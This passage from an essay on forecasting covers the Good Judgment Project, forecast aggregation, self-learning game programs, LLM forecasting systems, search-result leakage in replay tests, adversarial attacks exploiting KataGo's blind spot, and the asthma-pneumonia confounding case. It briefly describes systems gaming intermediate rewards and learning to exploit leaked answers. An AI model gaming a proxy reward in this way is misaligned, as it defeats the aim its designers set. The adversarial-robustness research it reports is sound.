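Stock pickers get quick feedback but have almost no cues to learn from. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, investors would buy it until the price reflected that information. An analyst may predict a company's sales well and still have no idea whether its shares are underpriced.

Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasting in the same class. They reasoned that Tetlock's experts failed because history is too complex to forecast, and asked what the twentieth century would have been like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female. The example is a good one, but the experts' failure does not by itself show that history is too complex to forecast. Simple extrapolation beat them on the same questions, so the environment must have had some regularities. The experts also rarely received clear feedback. To find out whether they lacked a regular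 enough environment or the chance to learn from feedback, someone had to give forecasters practice, score their political forecasts and see whether they improved.

### The Good Judgment Project

That test came between 2011 and 2015, when IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran forecasting tournaments for five university groups. The Good Judgment Project won every year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years.

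The researchers recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. More than 2,200 people started the first year. Most were American men and nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate training, so they were not representative of the public, but few would have called themselves experts on every subject they forecast.

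Over the two years, participants forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and participants could revise their probabilities at any time. Their payment did not depend on accuracy, but leaderboards showed the best Brier scores.

The researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to consider how often similar events had happened before, average estimates from several sources, extend trends, and watch for overconfidence. Teams of up to 25 people in the first year, and 15 in the second, exchanged news and arguments on a website. After the first year, the top 60 performers, about 2% of the field, became the first superforecasters, and the researchers put them in five teams of 12.

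The published Brier scores run from 0 to 2, because they count "yes" and "no" as separate outcomes. The table halves them to match the scale on which someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Some questions had more than two outcomes, so the match is not exact.

| Forecasters in the second year | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
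| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

People chose which questions to answer, so some of these gaps may exist because some people chose easier questions. But training, teamwork and the elite teams still helped after the researchers adjusted for question difficulty. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, put the gain from training at 6% to 11% a year, a large gain for 45 minutes of training. Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds* puts the gain from teamwork at about 10%. Superforecasters' scores were about a third lower than those of trained teams in the middle weeks of a question.

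The superforecasters' lead is harder to explain than the other gains because they were not chosen at random. They were talented, had talented teammates and worked very hard, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams. Luck was not the main cause. People who win by luck fall back towards the average in the next round, but Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) found in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that superforecasters did not do so in either of two years. The researchers attribute the lead to a mixture of ability, task-specific skills, motivation and stimulating teammates.

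Writers often express this lead as a longer horizon. A Hindustan Times report on the first AI victory in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, says the 2015 paper found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead, a horizon five times as long. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a version with 100 days instead of 60, which makes the horizon three times as long, and warns that the result may not hold for other kinds of question. The table is broadly consistent with this, since superforecasters in a question's first week did about as well as untrained people working alone in its last week.

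Forecasters were well calibrated overall, but overconfident when they called events certain. Those events happened only about 70% of the time when the forecast was made soon after a question opened, and about 90% when it was made near the close. The researchers attributed this overconfidence to people who failed to update their forecasts.

So political events a few months ahead do contain regularities that people can learn when their forecasts are scored. This doesn't refute Kahneman and Klein's claim about long-range forecasts, because few of the questions covered events even a year ahead. All the groups also did badly on some short-range questions. In September 2011 the best forecasters put the chance of a deadly clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year at about 20%, and lowered it as the weeks passed. Then, in December, a Chinese fisherman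 stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on that question, worse than the 0.655 of untrained people working alone.

### How groups exceed individuals

A group can know more than any member because its members have learned different things. It can also predict better for a purely statistical reason, which applies even if no member is an expert. If each person's estimate contains a shared error b and a personal error of typical size s, and the personal errors are independent, then for n people:

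Expected squared error of the average = b² + s²/n

Suppose people estimate how many visitors a festival will attract, and each is typically off by 200 for unrelated reasons. They may also all have read an outdated report on ticket sales, which would make every estimate 100 too high. The table gives the typical error of their average estimate, which is the square root of the formula.

| People averaged | Typical error if nobody read the report | Typical error if everybody read it |
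|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 224 |
| 25 | 40 | 108 |
| 400 | 10 | 100 |

Averaging people's forecasts removes nearly all of the errors particular to each person, but none of the errors they share. The average forecast of a thousand economists who trained on the same textbook may therefore be little more accurate than the average of 25 of them.

*Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* reports that the typical forecaster did no better than chance over 54 questions. The plain average of everyone's forecasts had a Brier score 29% lower (lower is better), and only six individuals beat it. A more elaborate method of combining the forecasts lowered the score by 47%, and no individual beat that.

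Averaging can also waste knowledge. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and three people each find a different, independent piece of evidence that would justify a forecast of 70%. Someone who had all three pieces should say about 93%, but the average is still 70%. If all three people had read the same article, 70% would be right. The Good Judgment Project therefore pushed its averages away from 50% (called extremising), strongly for people working alone and not at all for superforecaster teams, whose members had already shared what they knew. It also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report that this method beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%. Atanasov (2023) cites work suggesting that a crowd's accuracy depends more on the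 forecasters' skill than on how their forecasts are combined.

These results provide surprisingly little evidence that specialist knowledge improves forecasting. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* argues that superforecasters' widely believed 30% lead over US intelligence analysts came partly from a better way of combining forecasts. When both groups traded in prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as the forecast, they did about equally well. In the best study it found on health questions, forecasters and health professionals also performed similarly. The analysts apparently had no advantage over volunteers reading the news, even though they had access to secrets. This suggests that practice at forecasting can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge on questions like these.

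Institutions also keep records and turn them into formulas. Lenders, for instance, have largely replaced loan officers' judgement with formulas. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, in which formulas were more accurate than professionals in 63, about equal in 65 and less accurate in 8. Formulas have the greatest advantage over people when cues are weak, because people apply them inconsistently, and when cues are almost perfect, because people's attention lapses. But a formula needs many similar cases and stable conditions, so somebody still has to notice when it has gone out of date.

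Combining people's forecasts with a model's can give better predictions than either alone. Mellers and McCoy's review describes one combination that beat human forecasters on questions such as the price of petrol in Nairobi. Another predicted the results of vaccine trials better than a statistical model did, because people's judgement added something the model had missed.

### Consequences that cross fields

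All this supports the objection as long as the question is in an area where somebody has learned to predict. People's expertise is often narrower than their job title suggests. Auditors who are good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. Intelligence analysts and psychotherapists may become confident because they get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, then extend that confidence to long-term judgements, on which they get very little.

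Some professionals, such as weather forecasters and engineers, tend to refuse questions outside their competence because they get clear feedback, suffer directly for mistakes and know who the right expert is. Their caution prevents bad forecasts, but it does not produce good ones for consequences that fall outside every field.

There is some evidence that organisations can close such gaps. The best comes from the Good Judgment Project, where researchers randomly assigned people to teams, and the teams beat individuals four years running. Team members came from many fields and were most accurate when they shared and discussed information. Another method is Klein's "premortem", in which a project team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member spends two minutes writing down why. People from every part of the project can then name effects that the planners have missed. The method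 is based on an experimental finding that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain, but this does not show that premortems prevent failures.

Organisations can also misunderstand a specialist's forecast. In 1961 President Kennedy asked his military chiefs to assess a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They put its chances at roughly 30% and wrote that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy apparently found it more encouraging, and the invasion failed. Stating the 30% figure would have prevented that misunderstanding. Yet Mellers and colleagues found in 2019 that American intelligence analysts still rarely gave numerical estimates.

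The tournaments came from IARPA, which the US government created after its intelligence analysts had missed important events, most notably the warning signs of the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*. Tournament organisers decide in advance what is worth predicting, whereas the owner of Wiener's bottle factory had no list of questions to work from. The Good Judgment Project scored people on how well they answered the organisers' questions, but not on whether they would have thought to ask them.

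## How a self-learning system predicts consequences

The Good Judgment Project scored its volunteers on about a hundred questions a year. A game-playing program can finish millions of practice games in a day and learn from the result of each one. Premise 2, that a self-learning system need not share people's limited foresight, rests partly on this difference in the amount of practice, and also on methods for tracing a late result back to the early choice that led to it.

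### Learning from late results

Suppose a program runs a simulated version of Wiener's bottle factory. It chooses full output in January, the warehouse fills up by March, and the firm goes bankrupt in June. The program has to learn that January's choice was a mistake, even though nothing went wrong until months later.

Temporal-difference learning does this by giving each situation a value, which is an estimate of the total reward still to come. After each step, the program compares its old estimate with a newer one and closes part of the gap:

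V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation before the step, s′ is the situation after it, r is the reward during the step, and V is the estimated value of a situation. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap that the program closes. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The arrow means that the result replaces the old V(s).

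Let bankruptcy bring a reward of −100 and every other step a reward of 0. All values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. In the first run, the step from January to March changes nothing, because both values are still 0. Then the full warehouse leads to bankruptcy, which ends the run, so no later value follows it:

V(March) = 0 + 0.5 × [−100 + 0 − 0] = −50

In the second run, full output in January again leads to a full warehouse in March:

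V(January) = 0 + 0.5 × [0 + (−50) − 0] = −25

January's value falls before the second run is over. Even if the program cut output in March and survived, it would already have learned that full output in January is risky. In a chain of 20 situations, the penalty takes 20 runs to reach the first situation in this basic version, though common variants update many earlier situations at once. Richard Sutton, the computer scientist who named the method in 1988, traced it back to Samuel's checkers program.

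A value is a conditional forecast that estimates how well things will go if the program makes a particular choice and then carries on as usual. It doesn't include the reasons, so an owner who saw a value of −25 on a screen would not learn that bottles were piling up.

The designer's choice of the discount factor, γ, also limits how far ahead the program plans. If γ is 0.9, a penalty 50 steps away counts for 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5% of its size. The program will therefore almost ignore distant harm, even harm it could predict.

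### Searching a few lines out of millions

A program can correct mistakes in its value estimates by looking ahead, but it has to be selective about which lines of play it examines. With 30 options at each of 6 steps, there are 30⁶ = 729 million lines. Six steps is about as far as practised players looked in the four-in-a-row experiments, and they managed it by ignoring nearly all the lines.

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move, meaning how promising the move looks, and a value for the position. Before each move, the program follows hundreds of lines of play. At every position along a line, it picks the move with the highest score:

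Score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the lines searched through a move so far, and P is the probability the network gives that move. N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A move with Q = 0.55 and P = 0.5 that the search has tried 80 times scores 0.55 + 0.5 × 10/81 = 0.61. A move with Q = 0.50 and P = 0.2 that it has tried 4 times scores 0.50 + 0.2 × 10/5 = 0.90, so the search tries that one next. If the move leads to bad positions, its Q drops and the search tries other moves.

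When a line reaches a new position, the program uses the network's value for that position instead of playing out the rest of the game, and includes it in the average for each move along the line. After the game, training shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search ranked highest and its values towards the final result. A better network then improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

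DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so its advantage came from choosing better positions to examine.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman note in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that chess experts often can't see why AlphaZero makes a move but understand it by the end of the game. They add that later versions of Stockfish, which use many hand-designed features, beat programs trained the way AlphaZero was. So a machine can plan better than people at chess without teaching itself, and self-learning matters most where nobody knows which features to design.

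### Planning in a learned world model

AlphaZero could look ahead because its programmers gave it the rules, which are a perfect world model for a board game. Nobody can write down such rules for a factory. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2019, learns a world model from experience instead.

MuZero's network turns what the program observes into an internal state, which is a list of numbers. For any action the program might take, the network predicts the next internal state and the reward. It also estimates the value of each internal state and which actions look promising there. The search runs entirely on these predicted states. In training, the program takes a stretch of past play, predicts five steps forward using the actions it actually took, and adjusts the network to reduce errors in its predicted rewards, values and action choices.

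MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, even though it didn't have the rules to search with. It also set a record for average performance on 57 Atari video games, where a program sees only the screen. These results are strong evidence that a machine can learn conditional forecasts from its own trials.

However, what the system learns to forecast depends on its reward. MuZero is trained to predict rewards, values and actions, not to reproduce the board or the screen. If a similar system ran the bottle factory and was rewarded only for output, its training would not require its world model to track unsold stock. The model could predict output very well but omit the unsold stock, which the owner needed to know about.

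### Long horizons and the learning signal

These methods work best when trials are easy to run, the score is clear and the program can go back to an earlier position to try something else. AlphaZero's chess training used 44 million games, each with an undisputed result. Barak and Edelman attribute its success partly to the small number of legal moves in chess and the ability to reset the board. A learned world model lets a program go back in simulation, but the program must first learn that model from real trials, and a firm can't run millions of trials that could bankrupt it.

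They also argue that the learning signal may fade exponentially as the horizon grows. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end. The table shows how many runs reach the end, and how many the system must start for 100 to finish.

| Steps | Runs alive, 5% dead ends per step | Runs needed for 100 to finish | Runs alive, 1% dead ends per step |
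|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 280 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 17,000 | 37% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 2.9 million | 13% |

Running a 200-step task 2.9 million times is feasible in a video game but not in a factory. The calculation assumes that a system learns only from runs that finish, but a system that learns values for intermediate steps can also learn from unfinished runs. Once it has a fair estimate for step 60, a run that gets that far improves the estimates for earlier steps, whatever happens next.

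Designers can also add intermediate rewards. With a reward every 20 steps, 36% of runs earn at least one even when dead ends are common. But the system may learn to collect the intermediate reward at the expense of the real aim. A factory owner, for example, might choose "bottles produced this month" as an intermediate reward.

Pretraining, which means first training on a large body of existing data, makes dead ends rarer. A system that starts with a rough idea of what people do in an office or a computer program wastes fewer steps. If pretraining cut the chance of a dead end from 5% to 1% per step, about as many runs would get through a 100-step task as got through a 20-step task before.

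Barak and Edelman expect powerful systems to learn most of their abilities from short-term objectives of this kind, such as predicting the next word. They estimate that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) a year. At that rate, a worker would need about 500,000 years to take in the trillion tokens used to train a model (the essay gives 5 million years, apparently a slip). When they wrote, reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, had had little success outside games. Developers have since applied it to forecasting the news.

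### Language models as forecasters

A language model learns a lot about how events usually go by learning to predict the next token of a text. When asked for a probability straight away, it relies on this general knowledge. Most forecasting systems of 2025 and 2026 therefore add a scaffold, a program that guides the model through research.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system built by the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents, which are copies of the model with separate tasks, and read 16 websites. After five minutes it had used 212 sources, at a cost of $8, and it gave a probability of 7%, because a vaccine or other remedy would have to work and reach the market in time, and people would have to be willing to use it. Another company's system gave 8.8%, and a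 human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is only partly reassuring, because all three may have made the same mistake and nobody can check before 2040.

Systems divide this work differently. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the leading system in July 2026 came from the company Cassi. It breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries for each, and discards stale or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning to produce the final probability.

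Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the company Mantic separates research from prediction. Research agents write a briefing, then a model sets out scenarios for when the event will happen and weights each one. Suppose the question is whether two countries will sign a treaty by June. The model might give a 30% weight to talks going well, with an 80% chance of signing by then, and a 70% weight to talks stalling, with a 10% chance. The forecast is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%.

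In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) had the model, as it searched, keep a written record of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. The record improved forecasts with two Gemini models but not with GPT-5.4, and Murphy could not establish why.

A single run is unreliable because one missed article can change the answer, so developers combine several runs, though they disagree about how. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that a model asked to weigh up the separate forecasts did worse than a plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor model that looked for disagreements between the runs and searched for facts to settle them did better. Murphy tried a similar final step, and it did worse than the plain average. The plain average is probably the safer choice until someone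 explains the difference.

Mantic found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 made such similar predictions that combining them helped little. Its best mix of five forecasts took two from its own specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Alur and colleagues also had to correct forecasts that were too close to 50%. For example, a model might give an event a 60% chance when 85% was justified. They moved the forecasts away from 50%, much as the Good Judgment Project did with its volunteers' forecasts.

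### Training on resolved questions

Developers can also train a model on questions whose outcomes are already known. The model answers each question several times, each answer receives a score, and training makes the reasoning behind the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Future-as-Label* (2026), for instance, used four attempts per event.

Suppose a model forecasts the same event four times, giving it probabilities of 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. If the reward is 1 minus the Brier score, the rewards are 0.64, 0.84, 0.91 and 0.99, with an average of 0.845. Training reinforces the reasoning behind the 70% and 90% forecasts, which scored above average, and discourages the reasoning behind the other two. If the true chance was 60%, this moves the model away from the right answer, and only the results of many other questions will correct it.

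Training a model to forecast takes many questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues had one model write about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, then used other models to filter them down to 52,000. Most of the answers were names or places, because bad reasoning still gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question about half the time.

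Rewarding only correct answers made the model badly overconfident. When the reward was only a version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, because a correct but unconfident guess earned almost nothing. Adding the two rewards together cut this to about 4%.

Mantic trained an open model on about 10,000 questions and raised its forecasting score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where 0 means answering 50% to every question and 100 means perfect foresight. Training helped more when the model had research briefings and scenario tools to reason with. Without them, the gain was 3 points instead of 7.

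Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also trained how the model searches, using 2,113 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model's calibration error fell by about a third, and it made fewer searches. They report that it beat much larger models, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. That claim deserves little weight, because the difference is tiny and both scores are worse than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%.

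One of their published records also shows that poor reasoning can get a good score. The trained model was asked whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, with a cutoff of 11 June 2026. It searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 election campaign, found little, and gave a 20% probability. No meeting took place, so the forecast got an excellent score of 0.04, which in training would have reinforced research that was two years out of date.

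Training of this kind also has a short horizon. Afifi and colleagues set their cutoffs 7 to 90 days before each outcome, and half the training forecasts in *AlphaBet* (2026) looked no more than 8 days ahead. Usable questions must resolve after the model's knowledge ends and before training starts. That interval is usually a year or two at most, so a current model can't practise five-year forecasts this way. The questions are also almost all event forecasts, whereas AlphaZero learned to predict the consequences of its own moves.

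### Replaying the past

All this training depends on a model being able to forecast the same event repeatedly without knowing the outcome. Its knowledge stops at a cutoff date, so developers can test it on later events that have already happened. They can ask about last year's election, change the model's instructions, wipe its memory and ask again, as the Hindustan Times report on the Metaculus Cup describes. Human forecasters can't forget a result once they have learned it, so they get only one honest attempt at each question.

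Replay also lets researchers change one part of a system at a time. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four web search services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions, then gave the saved results to different models after the outcomes were known. Switching the search service changed one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four main models' scores differed by only 0.027. Where the models trailed the market badly, lacking public information hurt their forecasts nearly three times as much as misreading the information they had.

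But the models sometimes misread evidence. One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All the models had read that the limits allowed at most 226, yet three of them put the probability between 43% and 60%, compared with the market's 6%.

Tao and colleagues saved the search results in advance because information about the outcome easily leaks into a replay. Researchers commonly try to prevent this by telling a search engine to return only pages from before a certain date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on about 390 resolved questions. Even with the filter, at least one page gave away the answer for 41% of the questions with Google and 55% with DuckDuckGo.

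Some of these pages had changed since publication, such as a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Others were old articles with a sidebar of recent headlines, or pages that displayed the wrong date. A page can also leak the answer by not mentioning an event. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

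Leaks have a large effect on scores. On 93 questions with a page that gave away the answer, a model's Brier score improved from 0.242 with clean pages to 0.108 with pages that contained strong leaks. El Lahib and colleagues chose those questions because they leaked, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller. Tao and colleagues found the same problem when they repeated their searches after the outcomes were known. Despite date filters, one service's results nearly gave away the outcome for 92% of the questions they checked.

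Leaks can also damage the model itself. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected for training contained the answer in their own text. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for giveaways that real questions don't have.

Better filters reduce these leaks. After Murphy combined four safeguards, about 1.5% of the remaining search results still contained later information, and *OracleProto* (2026) found 137 leaks in 10,000 filtered results. Even these low rates matter because a forecast may draw on dozens of results. If leaks were spread at random, a forecast using 50 results at the *OracleProto* rate would have an even chance of including at least one. Leaks probably cluster on a few questions, and many don't reveal the answer, but they alone could still account for a small advantage over human forecasters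 in a replay.

The model may also have seen the outcome in training. Developers don't always publish a training cutoff date, and the Qwen3 models that Chandak and colleagues used gave inconsistent dates when asked. The only complete protection is to record the forecast before the event happens, which means developers must wait for the event before they can score the forecast.

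## Whether machine foresight holds outside its training

A learning system may be skilled only at the kinds of problems it trained on, as the early checkers programs' poor endgames suggested. If today's systems have the same limit, their foresight is as specialised as a weather forecaster's, and premise 2 holds only in areas where they have trained. The clearest evidence comes from Go, where the best programs are normally far stronger than any person.

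### A superhuman player with a blind spot

Go players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo learned the game much as AlphaZero did, by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program.

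The adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position. When a self-play program looks ahead, it predicts its opponent's moves by working out what it would play itself. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This gave it good forecasts of how one particular opponent would respond to a given move, the advantage that Wiener attributed to Nelson.

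The first adversary won on a technicality by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

A new adversary, trained against the corrected version, found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched about 4,000 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

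By ordinary standards the adversary plays badly, and amateurs beat it. It also looked ahead much less than KataGo, searching 600 positions per move, and searching more did not help it. In the longest games, KataGo searched about 17,000 times as many positions as the adversary and still lost. Extra search helped KataGo somewhat, but it couldn't make up for a network that misjudged the ring.

In the games it lost to the adversary, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game. Often the estimate fell sharply only one move before the adversary captured its ring of stones. A wrong forecast of 99% has a Brier score of 0.98, almost the worst possible.

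People can use the same trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The same player also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat almost anyone. Other people have since used the ring to beat several other leading programs.

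None of this contradicts KataGo's superhuman strength, because playing strength is an average over the games that ordinary opponents produce. Suppose a ring decides one ordinary game in 10,000, and KataGo's forecasts have a Brier score of 0.98 in those games and 0.10 in the rest. Its average score is:

0.9999 × 0.10 + 0.0001 × 0.98 ≈ 0.1001

Nobody would notice the weakness in that average. KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals used it, yet as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness. But an opponent who knows about the ring can steer every game towards it, and then KataGo's score is 0.98. Good average predictions are therefore weak evidence of how a system will do when an opponent chooses the situations.

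The comparison with people is a little unfair to KataGo, which could not learn from its losses during a match. A person who had lost one ring of stones would watch for the next. People may also have blind spots of this kind that no one has found, because nobody can play endless practice games against an unchanging human champion.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version. After further training, the adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against a version that searched 4,096 positions per move.

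In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo that had practised on many more attack positions. They also had KataGo and an adversary take turns training against each other for nine rounds. Finally, they built a program that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudges a ring that covers much of the board. In a transformer, every part of the board can directly affect every other part.

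The researchers then trained a fresh adversary against each repaired program.

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Games lost to the new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo after practice on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo after more of this practice, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

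All four adversaries in the table used some kind of ring. People see only slight differences between the new rings and the old one, and can defend against them just as easily. The repaired programs seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea, which people can explain to a beginner. Since the transformer failed too, the researchers suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself gains little from exploring unusual strategies.

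The repairs did make attacks harder. One adversary beat the nine-round version in 81% of games when it searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that the December 2023 version's losses fell from 65% to 27% when it searched 16 times as many positions. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* suggested that some of the newer attacks delay the damage until it is too many moves away for the network to predict. This conjecture would help explain why searching further makes these attacks less successful.

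Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined both types of network in one program. This cut the ring attack's success rate from 70% to 24% in a test based on 24 existing games. The result is promising, but Tseng and colleagues' repairs also worked against old attacks and failed only against newly trained adversaries. Finding a new attack takes much more computing than defending against a known one, 18 times as much in the nine-round experiment.

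### Accurate records, wrong action

KataGo at least learned from the results of its own moves, whereas many prediction systems learn only from records of what people did. Their predictions can be accurate until somebody acts on them.

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers considered them too risky to use on real patients. They were worried because a less accurate model, made of readable rules, had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

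Asthmatics with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, explains that this was because doctors considered them to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care, and because asthmatics tended to seek help sooner. If a hospital had used the neural network to decide whom to admit, it might have sent asthmatics home.

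Some invented figures show how this happens. Suppose 10% of patients without asthma die. Among asthmatics, 20% would die with ordinary care but only 5% with intensive care, and doctors give intensive care to 95% of them. The death rate for asthmatics in the records is then:

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%

A model that predicts 5.75% is correct about asthmatics whom doctors treat as usual. But if the hospital sees the low figure and switches them to ordinary care, 20% die. Statisticians distinguish the two quantities as follows:

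P(death | asthma) = 5.75%

P(death | asthma, do(ordinary care)) = 20%

The word "do" marks an action that somebody imposes, whatever would have happened otherwise. The first quantity supports an event forecast, and the second is a conditional forecast. Records from a million more patients would only make the 5.75% estimate more precise. Real records might include a few asthmatics who got ordinary care, but doctors probably chose the mildest cases for it, so even their death rate could be misleadingly low. A reliable answer would require withholding intensive care from some asthmatics at random, and Caruana considers collecting such data unethical.

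Deleting the asthma rule would not have made the neural network safe. A later type of model gives each factor a separate score that doctors can inspect and edit. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, this model showed that chest pain and heart disease also appeared to lower the risk of death. The researchers believe the neural network had learned these patterns too, but nobody knew because the rule-based model had missed them.

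Whether such a model is wrong depends on what people use it for. Caruana (2022) considers the pneumonia model good for health insurers but thinks it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual care, whereas a doctor may change that care.

The pneumonia models and KataGo have a similar weakness. KataGo predicted well against opponents who played roughly as it did, and the pneumonia models predicted well while doctors treated asthmatics as before. A good conditional forecast stays accurate when behaviour changes, including when the forecast causes the change.

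### General models in unfamiliar games

KataGo and the pneumonia models each learned a single task. General models learn from text and other data about many subjects. Such a model may have learned how to work out an unfamiliar situation, as an educated person can learn the rules of a new game by playing it. If so, a Go program's blind spots are poor evidence about what general models can do.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this ability. Players get no instructions and must work out what each action does, what the rules are and how to win. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. AI models did very badly at first. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the test appeared in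 March 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the highest at 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two later models.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a different one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the program that shows the model the game and passes back its moves. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

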